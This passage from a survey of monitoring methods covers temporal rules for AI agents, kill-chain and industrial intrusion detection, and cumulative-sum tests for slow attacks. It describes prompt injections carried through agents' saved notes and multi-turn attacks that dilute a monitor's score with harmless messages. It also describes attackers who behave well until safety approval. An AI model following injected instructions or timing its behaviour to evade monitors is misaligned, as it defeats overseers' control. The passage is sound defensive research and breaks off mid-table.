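Developers can also skip the translation. In *AgentLTL* (2026), they write the temporal rules directly in terms of the agent's tools and the types of data those tools accept. This avoids misreadings by a model, but again requires someone who knows the notation.

*AutoSpec*, from June 2026, revises expert-written rules using a set of runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It collects the rules' false alarms and missed attacks, looks for the properties that best tell them apart, and edits the rules accordingly. In its main example, a rule that flagged every network call raised false alarms on nine scripts that only installed software, so the system added an exception for installers. It then found a script that had stolen credentials without triggering the rule, and added a condition for programs that read credentials and contact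 an outside computer.

In *AutoSpec*'s held-out test runs of agents executing code, false alarms fell from 31 to 2 and missed attacks from 1 to 0. For simulated household robots, missed cases fell from 35 to 3, while false alarms rose from 0 to 4. The household figures seem to cover all 52 unsafe runs in the collection, including those that shaped the rules. On robot tasks held back to represent future tasks, the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 at best, was 0.84 instead of 0.93.

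But the learned rules hardly involve order. Each one judges a single event and its immediate context, and *AutoSpec* leaves temporal operators to future work. A condition such as "reads credentials and contacts an outside computer" doesn't specify which happens first, although an agent that makes contact before reading the credentials has leaked nothing. This weakness would not have shown up in the data, because the runs with code averaged only 1.4 events. It is not yet known whether a system can learn rules with "since" or time limits from labelled runs.

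### Harm in the meaning of text

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that rules about order don't take the meaning of a text into account. They apply to events such as "delete" and "send", so an email with dangerous medical advice is the same event as an email with good advice. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the harm in about 29% of the STAC attacks depends on what a text means. They also ran their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records in which most of the unsafe cases involve leaked private information, false claims or bad advice. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging records at random. MENTOR controls only an agent's tool calls, and Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for agents that have to converse with people.

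Another component can solve part of the problem by reading the text and passing its conclusion to the temporal rules as an event. MENTOR has a language model read each tool's reply and choose one label from a short list, such as "500 km or more". Small open-weight models did this badly until the researchers trained one for the job. If a label is wrong, the monitor still records it as fact, and every later verdict may depend on it. In one of Ferrando's workflows, the temporal monitor received a label marking a report as free of secrets and allowed it. The second monitor blocked the report because it read the text itself, but it only searched for one fixed phrase and would have let through a secret worded any other way.

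## Attacks made of stages: the kill chain and learned sequences

A temporal rule such as "no deletion without an approval" covers a few events that somebody can name in advance. A break-in to a company's network can take months and dozens of steps, most of which nobody can predict. But an intruder can't take them in just any order, because many are impossible until earlier ones have succeeded.

In a staged attack, each step makes the next possible. Step B depends on step A if B requires something the attacker gained in A, such as a password or a way into a building. For example, a thief who wants the papers in a locked cabinet in a locked office must get into the office before opening the cabinet.

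| Step | Needs | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| copy the office key | nothing | the office key |
| copy the cabinet key | nothing | the cabinet key |
| enter the office | the office key | access to the cabinet |
| open the cabinet | access and the cabinet key | the papers |

Only three of the 24 possible orders work. The thief has to copy the office key, enter the office and open the cabinet in that order, but can copy the cabinet key at any point before opening the cabinet. Unlike at Seveso, where the wrong order caused the harm, a wrong order here prevents the theft because the thief reaches a lock without the key.

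### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, divided a computer intrusion into seven stages in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They called the sequence a "kill chain", a term borrowed from military targeting.

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and chooses targets.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder hides a malicious program in an ordinary-looking file.
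3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the program starts to run, usually because of a software flaw.
5. Installation: it sets up a back door, so that the intruder can return.
6. Command and control: the back door contacts the intruder's server and takes orders from it.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals data, does damage or moves on to other computers.

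In the kill chain model, an intruder has to complete every stage, so a defender who blocks any one stage stops the attack. Intruders also reuse their tools, so defenders who study each failed attempt can recognise the next one by whatever the intruder didn't change.

One example is a series of three emails sent to Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first, on 3 March, had an attachment that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet patched. The second, on 4 March, came from the same sender and carried the same malicious program. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender, recipients and subject, and it used a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. A defence that looked only for known flaws would have let it in. But it came through the same network address as the second email and carried the same back door, and the defenders blocked it on delivery.

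This is a company's account of its own success, chosen to illustrate the method. It doesn't include how many intrusions the same defenders missed.

### Repeated, skipped and hidden stages

Real intrusions often don't follow the seven stages in order. An intruder who controls one computer can use it to attack another, repeating several stages inside the network. An intruder with a stolen password can log in without exploiting a flaw or installing anything. The first two stages mostly happen out of the defender's sight, because the intruder reads public web pages and prepares the file on a private computer. Defenders can sometimes reconstruct these stages later. In 2009, the analysts found evidence of reconnaissance when they discovered that the intruder had copied a harmless document from a conference organiser's website.

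Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that most detections reveal only one stage, and that the earlier stages have already succeeded by then. Blocking a stage stops the attack only if the intruder has no other way to get what that stage provided. Hiding the office key doesn't keep the thief out if a window is open. The defender has to block something that every remaining route needs.

One response is to drop the fixed order of stages. MITRE (2012), an American non-profit research organisation, at first recommended analysing threats across the whole kill chain. Its later catalogue of intruders' methods, ATT&CK, groups them by purpose, such as getting in, gaining more rights or moving to other computers, and doesn't require any particular order. Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, draws on ATT&CK to describe attacks as processes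 that usually, but not necessarily, begin with reconnaissance.

An unordered catalogue of attack techniques fits more attacks than the kill chain does, but it gives defenders less guidance after an alarm. With the kill chain, a defender alerted to a back door knows to look for the delivery that came before it. Recording what each step requires and what it gives the attacker keeps some of that guidance without fixing the whole order. For example, an intruder using administrator rights must have obtained them earlier, so the defender can look for an exploited flaw or a stolen password.

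### Combining alarms from several stages

A defender can have a separate detector for each stage and raise an overall alarm when enough of them respond. If each of n detectors responds with probability p, the chance that at least k respond is

Σ (from j = k to n) of n! / (j! (n − j)!) × pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Suppose an attack has seven stages, each with its own detector. Each detector flags its stage with probability 0.6 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.05 in a harmless case, such as a normal week on one computer. The last two columns assume that one case in a thousand is an attack.

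| Detectors that must respond | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 30.2% | 100 | 30,136 |
| 2 | 98.1% | 4.4% | 98 | 4,434 |
| 3 | 90.4% | 0.4% | 90 | 375 |
| 4 | 71.0% | 0.02% | 71 | 19 |

Requiring three responses instead of one loses about a tenth of the attacks and removes almost 99% of the false alarms. It also delays the alarm, which comes before the seventh stage in 82% of attacks when three responses are required, compared with 99.6% when one is required.

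These figures assume that the detectors' errors are independent, but false alarms often have a common cause. When a technician installs new software, for example, an unfamiliar file arrives, a new program starts and it contacts an unknown server, so several detectors may respond to the same harmless installation. Suppose 5% of harmless cases have a common cause like this, and each detector raises a false alarm in half of them. Even if each detector's overall false alarm rate stays at 5%, the rate for three responses rises to 3.9%, about ten times the figure in the table.

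Misses can have a common cause too. Suppose each detector has a 0.9 probability of detecting a careless intruder and a 0.3 probability of detecting a careful one, and half of all intruders are careless. The average is still 0.6, but requiring three responses now catches only 68% of attacks, and only 35% of those by careful intruders. Hidden stages can also reduce detection. If the defender can't observe the first two stages, requiring three of the remaining five detectors to respond catches 68% of attacks, even if their errors are independent.

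The defender could also require the alarms to follow the order of the kill chain. Three unrelated false alarms from different stages fall into that order only one time in six, so this requirement would remove most of the remaining false alarms. But it would miss an intruder who took the stages in a different order.

### Valid commands, harmful sequences

In factories and utilities, small computers called controllers operate valves, pumps and motors, and a central server sends them commands. An intruder who reaches the network that connects them may be able to do damage with commands operators use every day. Caselli, Zambon and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Message Sequences for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, call this a sequence attack, in which each message is valid but the order or timing is harmful.

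In laboratory tests, some controllers crashed when they received valid programming messages in an inconsistent order. Timing can also cause harm. Opening and closing the main valves of a water pipeline in quick succession can create pressure waves that burst the pipes, although the same operations would be harmless if spread over a day.

Another of their examples doesn't depend on order, although they present it as if it does. An attacker fully opens the valve that lets steam into a pipe and closes the one that lets it out. Each command is legal by itself, but together they raise the pressure to a dangerous level. The valves end up in the same positions whichever command comes first, so this case fails the reordering test. An interlock like the one on the two-valve reactor could prevent the attack.

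### Learning the normal order of messages

Few plants have a complete written description of which messages may follow which. Caselli and colleagues therefore learned the order from recorded traffic, using a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next message depends only on the current one. They estimated each probability by counting:

probability of B after A = (times B followed A) / (times any message followed A)

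If "read the level" occurred 200 times and "read the pressure" came next 190 times, that transition has a probability of 0.95. The model also stores the average time between the two messages and how much that time varies.

They proposed two kinds of alarm. One could respond to a transition that never occurred in normal traffic, which would suit attacks on order. The other could respond when a familiar transition becomes much more frequent than usual, as when someone keeps opening and closing a valve. They left building such a monitor for later and studied whether normal traffic was regular enough for one to work.

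They recorded traffic at a water treatment plant, a gas storage and pipeline operator, and a gas distribution network, for between one and five days. On one connection at the water plant, 30 transitions made up 99.8% of the traffic. But the connection carried about ten million events in five days, so a monitor that flagged any transition outside those 30 would have raised about 4,000 alarms a day. Several parts of the server's software seem to have shared the connection, which probably explains the irregularity. Each part sent its own requests in a regular order, but random delays changed how the requests interleaved.

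At the gas storage operator, the model of one connection had about 280 kinds of message and 1,280 of the 78,400 possible transitions between them. Some transitions occurred only once. Many coincided with entries in the plant's log that recorded a person intervening, for example to cancel an alarm. A monitor that treats rare transitions as suspicious would therefore often flag actions by the plant's own staff.

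Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre (2022), in *Exploiting the Temporal Behavior of State Transitions for Intrusion Detection in ICS/SCADA*, point out that more training data doesn't simply solve this. With too little, the model flags small, harmless deviations as attacks. With too much, nearly every transition appears in the data at least once, so the model rules out very little. A large model also takes a long time to analyse. Ferling (2016), in *Sequence attacks on SCADA systems*, rebuilt the method with a smaller model and reports that it could still identify most types of sequence attack.

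The Markov chain is also limited because it predicts each message only from the one before it. Suppose a plant has two normal recipes, "acid, stir, drain" and "water, stir, heat". The sequence "acid, stir, heat" contains only familiar transitions, so the Markov chain accepts it, although neither recipe heats acid. A model that used the previous two messages would flag the sequence. But with 280 kinds of message there are 78,400 possible pairs, and the model would need far more data to learn what normally follows each one.

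### Learning rules from normal operation

Koucham, Mocanu and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Process-Aware Attacks in Sequential Control Systems*, looked for temporal rules that normal operation never breaks. Such a rule can connect events no matter how many others occur between them, as in "no heating between adding acid and draining". They used the states of valves, motors and sensors instead of network messages, so that an engineer could understand from an alarm what had gone wrong in the plant.

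Their test plant mixed ingredients in two phases. The plant was simulated, but a real controller ran it. The method had four steps:

1. Start with templates such as "X never happens between Y and Z", and fill them with every combination of the plant's 20 sensors and actuators. This gave 407,820 candidate rules.
2. Discard any rule that the recorded normal operation breaks.
3. Discard rules that the recording could not have broken. If valve 1 never opened, "the motor stays on after valve 1 opens" holds trivially.
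4. Discard redundant rules, and those about equipment that the current phase doesn't use.

After the third step, 7,206 rules remained for the first phase and 16,269 for the second. The fourth step reduced these to 719 and 1,908. A later paper, *Efficient Mining of Temporal Safety Properties for Intrusion Detection*, focuses on further reducing redundant rules.

Koucham and colleagues learned the rules from 20 minutes of normal operation and tested them on 40 minutes that included 15 attacks, such as opening an outlet before mixing had finished. The rules detected all 15. They also raised false alarms, mainly about one valve that operators were allowed to use but had not touched during training. The system had learned that this valve never closes during the first phase, so closing it then triggered an alarm. An engineer can read such a rule, see that it is wrong and delete it, which is much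 harder with a table of probabilities.

A single attack could break up to 30 rules, and someone has to work out which violations matter. The test is also small, and it assumes the sensor readings are accurate. An attacker who can falsify them could hide the forbidden sequence.

Rules about order alone also miss attacks that prolong a normally brief state. Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre describe a tank whose outlet valve should close once the tank is empty. The valve normally stays open for only seconds after the tank empties, but an attacker can wait for that moment and then stop it from closing. No forbidden event takes place, so only a limit on how long the state may last would reveal the attack. Their detector learns how long each change normally takes, and it caught attacks that detectors without timing missed.

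### Moving a detector to another plant

Most of these methods were developed on data from one or a few plants. Wolsing tested existing detectors on data their designers had not used, in experiments that partly date from 2022. One detector used a Markov chain of messages, and another checked the average time between messages.

| Attack | Malicious messages caught by the Markov chain | Malicious messages caught by the timing check |
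|---|---|---|
| flooding a power grid's network | 100% | 100% |
| changing, adding and replaying grid messages | 95% | 0% |
| altering values inside messages on another network | 0% | 98% |

The Markov chain detected nothing in the last case because the attacker changed the contents of the messages but not their order. The timing check may have worked because intercepting a message delays it. Averaging over all three attacks would hide this difference between the detectors. *Poster* (2026) makes the same criticism of industrial intrusion detection in general, and proposes choosing detectors according to the threats a plant currently faces.

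Wolsing also compared four detectors that monitor the physical process instead of the messages. Their designers had all tested them on a water treatment plant. Wolsing trained them from scratch on each new dataset, so the results show whether the methods transfer, not whether a trained model does. The table gives the share of attacks detected, with the number of separate false alarms in brackets.

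| What the detector learns | Water treatment | Water distribution | Power generation | City water network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to predict the next readings | 75% (36) | 64% (7) | 26% (14) | 14% (1) |
| the order and length of phases | 56% (27) | 57% (3) | 46% (4) | 14% (2) |
| the usual shape of one signal | 44% (14) | 36% (3) | 16% (51) | 79% (32) |
| rules about the present state | 86% (185) | 43% (2) | 50% (14) | 100% (865) |

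The detector that learns the order and length of phases did as well on the second water plant as on the first, but its 46% on power generation is misleading because its four false alarms there covered large parts of the record. The 100% in the last row is meaningless because that detector raised an alarm almost constantly. The city network recorded its readings once an hour instead of once a second, which probably made regular patterns harder to find.

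Using a trained model at another plant is harder still, because the normal order of events depends on the local equipment and program. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) warns that a detector may become less accurate even at its own plant after the plant changes. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on one industrial dataset and testing on another lowered the F1 score by up to 30 percentage points.

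Adapting the model can help. Wang (2026), in *Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, matched typical traffic patterns between a gas system and a water storage system and reached an average F1 score of 0.838 on attacks that were new to the model. These three papers cover intrusion detectors in general, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors that learn order.

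### Linking events by cause

A detector that compares each event with the one before it has trouble when harmless events separate the steps of an attack. A provenance graph avoids this by linking events through what they used and produced. Its points represent programs, files, network connections and other such objects, and each arrow records that a program read a file, wrote one or started another program. If a program reads a planted document on Monday and writes a file that another program sends out on Friday, the path from document to connection has only a few arrows, however much else happened during the week.

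The arrows also need times or sequence numbers, because a program can't have copied anything from the planted document into a file it wrote before reading that document.

The main weakness is that a path shows only possible influence. Suppose a program reads 100 files and writes one file after each read. Each written file could depend on every file read before it, which makes 5,050 possible links, even if each written file actually depends only on the last file read. If one of the first few files read were malicious, nearly every file the program wrote would be suspect. The same problem arises with AI agents, because any text in an agent's working memory might affect any later action.

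Researchers are still assembling data to test such graphs on industrial systems. *ProvICS* (2026) provides a public dataset with 48 hours of normal operation and 22 hours containing four attack campaigns. It links program activity to the messages sent to a real controller and the resulting physical changes, so a detector can follow an attack from a computer to the equipment. Detectors trained only on the normal hours found useful signals in the different kinds of record. But the data come from a single installation, so they can't show whether a detector would work elsewhere.

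### Influence distance in AI agents

Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, used a provenance graph to measure how far a malicious instruction is from the harmful action it aims at. Step distance is the number of steps between the two in the trace. Influence distance is the length of the shortest path between them when the graph also contains links of four kinds:

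- an agent saves something and later reads it back
- a tool returns an identifier that appears in a later call
- the agent makes several calls at once
- a tool call produces a result

An agent may read a malicious instruction, save it in a note at step 6 and open the note at step 24, just before sending an email. The instruction comes many steps before the email, but the note connects them closely. In one recorded run of 26 events, the instruction and the email were 16 steps apart in the trace but only five links apart in the graph.

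The experiment combined 15 long tasks, six planted instructions and four models, for a total of 360 runs. These runs produced 454 pairs of an instruction and a sensitive action. The influence distance was shorter than the step distance in 440 pairs (96.9%). The median influence distance was 12, and the median step distance was 23.

The 96.9% is partly to be expected, because the graph contains every step of the trace plus extra links. The influence distance therefore can't be longer than the distance along the trace, and one useful shortcut makes it shorter. Three of the six planted instructions created such a shortcut by having the agent save and retrieve a note. Without the links between calls and their results, the share was 91.0%. On banking tasks, which were shorter and involved no saved notes, the share without those links was 33.8%.

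They then tested whether attacks succeeded more often when the influence distance was much shorter than the step distance. They used the 274 pairs from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and controlled for step distance, attack type and model. The gap did not significantly predict success (p = 0.088), though a small effect might still appear in a larger sample. Step distance did predict success, with each extra step lowering the odds by about 10%.

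The differences between models were much larger. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the influence distance was shorter in every pair, yet only one attack succeeded in 180 runs. With GPT-4o, 69% of the attacks succeeded. A short path creates an opportunity for a malicious instruction to work, but whether the agent follows it depends largely on the model.

Hossain and Haldar also simulated a monitor that blocks a sensitive action if it lies within k influence links of untrusted content, and compared it with one that counts steps instead. At the same k, the influence monitor blocks everything the step-counting monitor blocks, so the table shows only the influence monitor's additional blocks.

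| k | Additional attacks blocked, out of 201 | Additional harmless actions blocked, out of 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 (2%) | 0 |
| 5 | 23 (11%) | 3 (4%) |
| 8 | 48 (24%) | 15 (21%) |
| 10 | 71 (35%) | 34 (47%) |

At k = 2, the monitor stopped five more attacks without blocking any more harmless actions, though a gain that small could be chance (p = 0.0625). By k = 10, the additional blocks stopped a larger share of the harmless actions than of the attacks.

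## Slow attacks: adding up weak evidence over time

In a slow attack, the steps are so small or so far apart that no single one stands out. Suppose a cashier takes $10 from a shop's till every day. Honest mistakes with change already leave the till a few dollars short or over each evening, so a single missing $10 doesn't prove theft, but after a year the shop has lost $3,650.

A defender can stop a staged attack by blocking a step that every remaining route includes. The cashier's thefts have no such step, because none depends on another. If the manager watches the till on Tuesday, the cashier can skip that day and resume on Wednesday. The harm comes from the total stolen, so the monitor has to add up evidence over time.

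The shop loses $3,650 whether the cashier takes it over a year or in one night, but going slowly makes the loss harder to notice in time to stop it. In radiotherapy, by contrast, spacing changes the amount of damage, because two fractions close together do more damage than two far apart.

### Splitting cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A drug dealer with $49,500 in cash can avoid a report by depositing $9,900 on each of five days. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money was earned legally. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, but only for people who act to evade the reporting rules.

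Under the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions at any of its branches in the country as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Two cash deposits of $6,000 by the same person at different branches on Monday therefore lead to a report if the bank knows about both, but one on Monday and one on Tuesday do not.

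The bank must also monitor deposits beyond that window. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling by the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, explains that deposits of $9,900 on different days need no cash report but are still structuring if the customer spread them out to avoid one. Banks need systems to detect this, and they report it separately as suspicious activity.

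A longer window would catch more of these customers, but also a larger number of honest ones. The table shows the largest total that each of three invented customers reaches in windows of different lengths.

| Customer | One business day | Five business days | Twenty business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug dealer, $9,900 on each of five days | $9,900 | $49,500 | $49,500 |
| smuggler, $4,000 once a week | $4,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
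| café, takings of $2,500 every business day | $2,500 | $12,500 | $50,000 |

With a limit of $10,000, the one-day window flags nobody. The five-day window flags the dealer and the café. Only the twenty-day window flags the smuggler, and over those twenty days the café has the largest total of the three. However long the window is, a customer who knows its length can keep every total just under the limit.

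A bank also can't tell the customer's purpose from the deposits alone. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for American bank examiners, warns that a bank should not assume structuring just because a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. The bank should look at the account's history first. FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators added that transactions near $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a suspicious activity report.

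Acting on the pattern alone has hurt honest people. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit of the US tax agency, examined investigations in which agents had seized money mostly because of the pattern of deposits. In 91% of the 278 sampled cases where the auditors could trace the money, the owners had obtained it legally. Many ran ordinary businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations, and the auditors found little evidence that anyone had checked them. The agency had already changed its policy in October 2014 to pursue only illegally obtained money, apart from exceptional cases.

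The 91% isn't a false-alarm rate, because some of those owners may have split their deposits on purpose, which is illegal even with lawful money, and because the sample doesn't include the many customers nobody investigated.

PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering raising the thresholds and taking into account how long a bank has known a customer.

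### Why averaging fails

Monitors for language models also have to combine weak signals. A program can score each of a user's messages for suspicion, but in a slow attack every message may score below the alarm threshold. One obvious approach is to average the scores.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, shows why this doesn't work. If every message scores 0.5, twenty messages also average 0.5, and they never reach a threshold of 0.7. Giving later messages more weight makes no difference. If each score is s and the weights are w₁ to wₙ, the average is

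(w₁s + … + wₙs) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) = s

More generally, an average can't exceed the highest score in it, so no number of messages below the threshold can raise an alarm.

Corll's alternative searches each message for suspicious phrases in several categories, such as claims that an administrator has authorised something. It then calculates

score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1)

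The formula adds 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three messages in a row, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The system blocks the conversation at 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the system blocks the conversation.

In Corll's test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and raised false alarms in 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, those rates would produce about 91 true alarms and 1,200 false ones in every 100,000 conversations.

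The harmless conversations were mostly real, but the attacks were synthetic. Corll assembled 579 of them from phrases in a collection of single-message attacks and wrote the other nine by hand. The formula caught no attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous wording, because every message scored zero.

The formula also accumulates less evidence than its name suggests, because it uses the share of messages that match, not their number. A conversation of two messages that each score 0.5 gets a total of 0.95, and so does a conversation of twenty. An attacker can therefore lower the score by adding harmless messages. With five suspicious messages out of twelve, or 50 out of 120, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 5/12 = 0.69, and the conversation continues. Harmless opening messages contributed to 15 of the 54 misses in the test.

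### The cumulative sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published a better way of adding up weak evidence in 1954. In his cumulative sum test, each event adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the event is during an attack than in normal operation. It is positive if the event fits an attack better and negative if it fits normal operation better. The total never falls below zero:

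Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log-likelihood ratio of event t)

The total starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the shortage in an honest till follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of $10. Let x be the day's shortage in units of $10, and let μ be the amount stolen each day in the same units. The bell curve's height at x is proportional to exp(−x²/2) for an honest till and exp(−(x − μ)²/2) for a dishonest one, so the log-likelihood ratio is

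μx − μ²/2

For a cashier who takes $10 a day, μ is 1 and each day adds x − 0.5. In the table, the cashier starts stealing on day 5. The threshold is only 4, to keep the example short.

| Day | Shortage | Added | Total | Total without the floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −$8 | −1.3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | $9 | +0.4 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4 | −$2 | −0.7 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 5 | $14 | +0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
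| 6 | $7 | +0.2 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| 7 | $19 | +1.4 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 8 | $4 | −0.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 9 | $16 | +1.1 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | $12 | +0.7 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

The alarm comes on day 10, the sixth day of theft, although no single shortage reached $20. Without the floor, the total that day would be only 2.4, because the earlier honest days would have built up credit that offset the thefts. After a thousand honest days, that credit would average 500 points, and the cashier could steal for about a thousand days before using it up. The floor prevents this credit from building up.

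The monitor has to remember only one number. It also needs no window, because old evidence disappears whenever the total returns to zero.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses tests of this kind with a threshold of log A, which guarantees an average of at least A events before a false alarm. For A = 10,000, the threshold is 9.2.

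### Slower theft takes more

Once the thefts begin, the average shortage is μ, so each day adds μ × μ − μ²/2 = μ²/2 on average. The number of days the total needs to reach h is therefore about

h / (μ²/2)

Halving the daily theft makes detection take four times as long. The cashier steals μ a day for that long, so the total theft before the alarm is about

μ × h / (μ²/2) = 2h/μ

| Stolen per day | μ | Days until the alarm | Total stolen |
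|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | 18 | $184 |
| $5 | 0.5 | 74 | $368 |
| $1 | 0.1 | 1,840 | $1,840 |

The cashier who takes a tenth as much each day gets away with ten times as much, though it takes five years.

A better test wouldn't shorten this delay by much. Cao proves that, for events with a yes-or-no outcome, no test can have a worst-case delay much shorter than log A divided by the average information per event. For the till, that information is μ²/2, which gives the same formula.

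A monitor without memory judges each day separately. To raise a false alarm only once in 10,000 days, as the cumulative sum does, it must ignore any shortage below about $37. It would take about 300 days to catch the cashier who steals $10 a day, compared with 18 for the cumulative sum.

The difference is also large if the attacker controls the readings. A cashier who counts the till alone can keep the recorded shortage slightly below $37 every day without ever triggering the monitor that has no memory. Against a cumulative sum tuned to $10 a day, the same cashier has to keep the average shortage at $5 or less, because anything more makes the total climb. In 2016, Urbina and co-authors compared the two kinds of detector in industrial control systems, where an intruder may falsify sensor readings. They found that, at the same false-alarm rate, detectors with memory better limited the damage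 an undetected attacker could do.

### Tests tuned to the wrong size

The delays in the table assume that the shop knows how much the cashier takes. If it tunes the test to δ and the real theft is μ, each day adds on average

δμ − δ²/2 = δ(μ − δ/2)

This is negative if the theft is less than half the amount the test is tuned to. The total then tends to fall, and an alarm comes only after a chance run of large shortages. Tuning the test to a very small theft makes it slow to catch larger ones. A test tuned to $1 a day would take about 97 days to catch the cashier who takes $10.

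The shop can instead run several tests, each tuned to a different amount. It converts each total back into a likelihood ratio, averages the ratios, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 10,000. Cao shows that the false-alarm guarantee still holds for this average. With three tests, a single test can trigger the alarm on its own if its ratio reaches 30,000, which corresponds to a total of 10.3 instead of 9.2.

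| Stolen per day | Test tuned to $10 | Three tests, tuned to $10, $5 and $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 18 days, $184 | 21 days, $206 |
| $5 | about 110 days, $540 | 82 days, $412 |
| $1 | about 12,500 days, $12,500 | 2,062 days, $2,062 |

The two larger figures in the middle column come from a finer approximation that allows for chance runs. The mixture takes about 12% longer than a perfectly tuned test, but it catches the $1 thief about six times as fast as the test tuned to $10.

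A cashier can still profit from stealing slowly, but a mixture limits how much. One who plans to stay for n days takes the most by stealing just slowly enough that the alarm comes on the last day. Setting the delay equal to n gives a daily theft of √(2h/n) and a total of √(2hn). With h at 9.2, the total is about $820 in one year and $1,640 in four. The possible loss grows with the square root of time, whereas against a badly tuned test it can grow in proportion to time.

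### When checking is expensive

All these delays are for a monitor that checks every event. For many AI systems, a person has to judge whether an answer was wrong or harmful, so checking every answer is too expensive.

Suppose a company tolerates errors in up to 5% of answers, and the rate rises to 10%. With a threshold of 9.2, a test that checks every answer detects the change after about 445 answers. If reviewers check a fixed 1% of answers, detection takes about 44,500 answers.

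They can do better by checking few answers at first and many more once something looks suspicious, but they must still wait for the first checked answer after the change. Cao proves that if a rule uses only earlier results to choose what to check, and checks a share b of answers in normal operation, the worst-case delay includes a wait of about 1/b. In this example, that makes the worst-case delay at least roughly 445 + 100 = 545 answers. No one knows whether any such rule achieves this minimum.

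A monitor can detect an attack sooner by using information it already has. If the attack also changes what users ask, a sudden shift in their questions can trigger closer checking. In Cao's experiments, however, harmless shifts sometimes made this kind of monitor request checks on nearly every answer.

### Cumulative sums for language models

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a cumulative sum to detect users who lead a language model toward harmful answers over several messages. At each turn, a small network estimates the risk from the model's internal activity. The system converts this estimate to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero.

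If the total is high but below the threshold, the system simulates how the conversation might continue. It runs eight simulations with messages drawn from attacks and eight with harmless messages, each three turns long. If the attack messages increase the total much more than the harmless ones, the system raises an alarm before the total reaches the threshold.

On three collections of conversations, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model's first harmful answer, with false-alarm rates between 6.6% and 8.0%. Yan and colleagues also tested the system on the main collection with parts removed, to measure the effect of those parts.

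| Version | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| without the cumulative sum | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| without the simulations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |

The cumulative sum reduced false alarms by over 40%, but it raised alarms later and missed more attacks, as any system does when it waits for evidence to accumulate.

The order of the messages mattered too. When the researchers shuffled them, the network became worse at telling attacks from harmless conversations on the same topics. Its score fell from 0.91 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

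These results provide little evidence about very slow attacks, because conversations in the main collection average only about five turns. The researchers tested only one model, which has 7 billion parameters. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside developers don't have for most commercial models.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, studies attackers who adapt to the monitor. An attacker can behave well until a system has passed its safety assessment and begin only afterwards, so no assessment that ends at approval can detect the attack, however strict it is. Stricter assessments also need more trials. For one simulated robot task in which the normal rate of unsafe events was 45%, ruling out an increase of one percentage point would take about 22,942 trials, and the budget allowed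 40. Halving the increase to be ruled out quadruples the number of trials, just as halving the increase quadruples the delay in the till example.

Monitoring therefore has to continue after approval. Singh proposes using a mixture of tests tuned to different violation rates, and permanently stopping the system if the mixture raises an alarm. He proves that the number of violations above the reference rate can grow at most slightly faster than the square root of the number of tasks, even if the attacker knows the rule and the current total. With a single test, an attacker who chooses the right rate can make this excess grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

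He also tried both monitors on live AI agents against an attacker who had that knowledge. Each of 48 deployments consisted of 24 tasks.

| Monitor | Violations per deployment |
|---|---|
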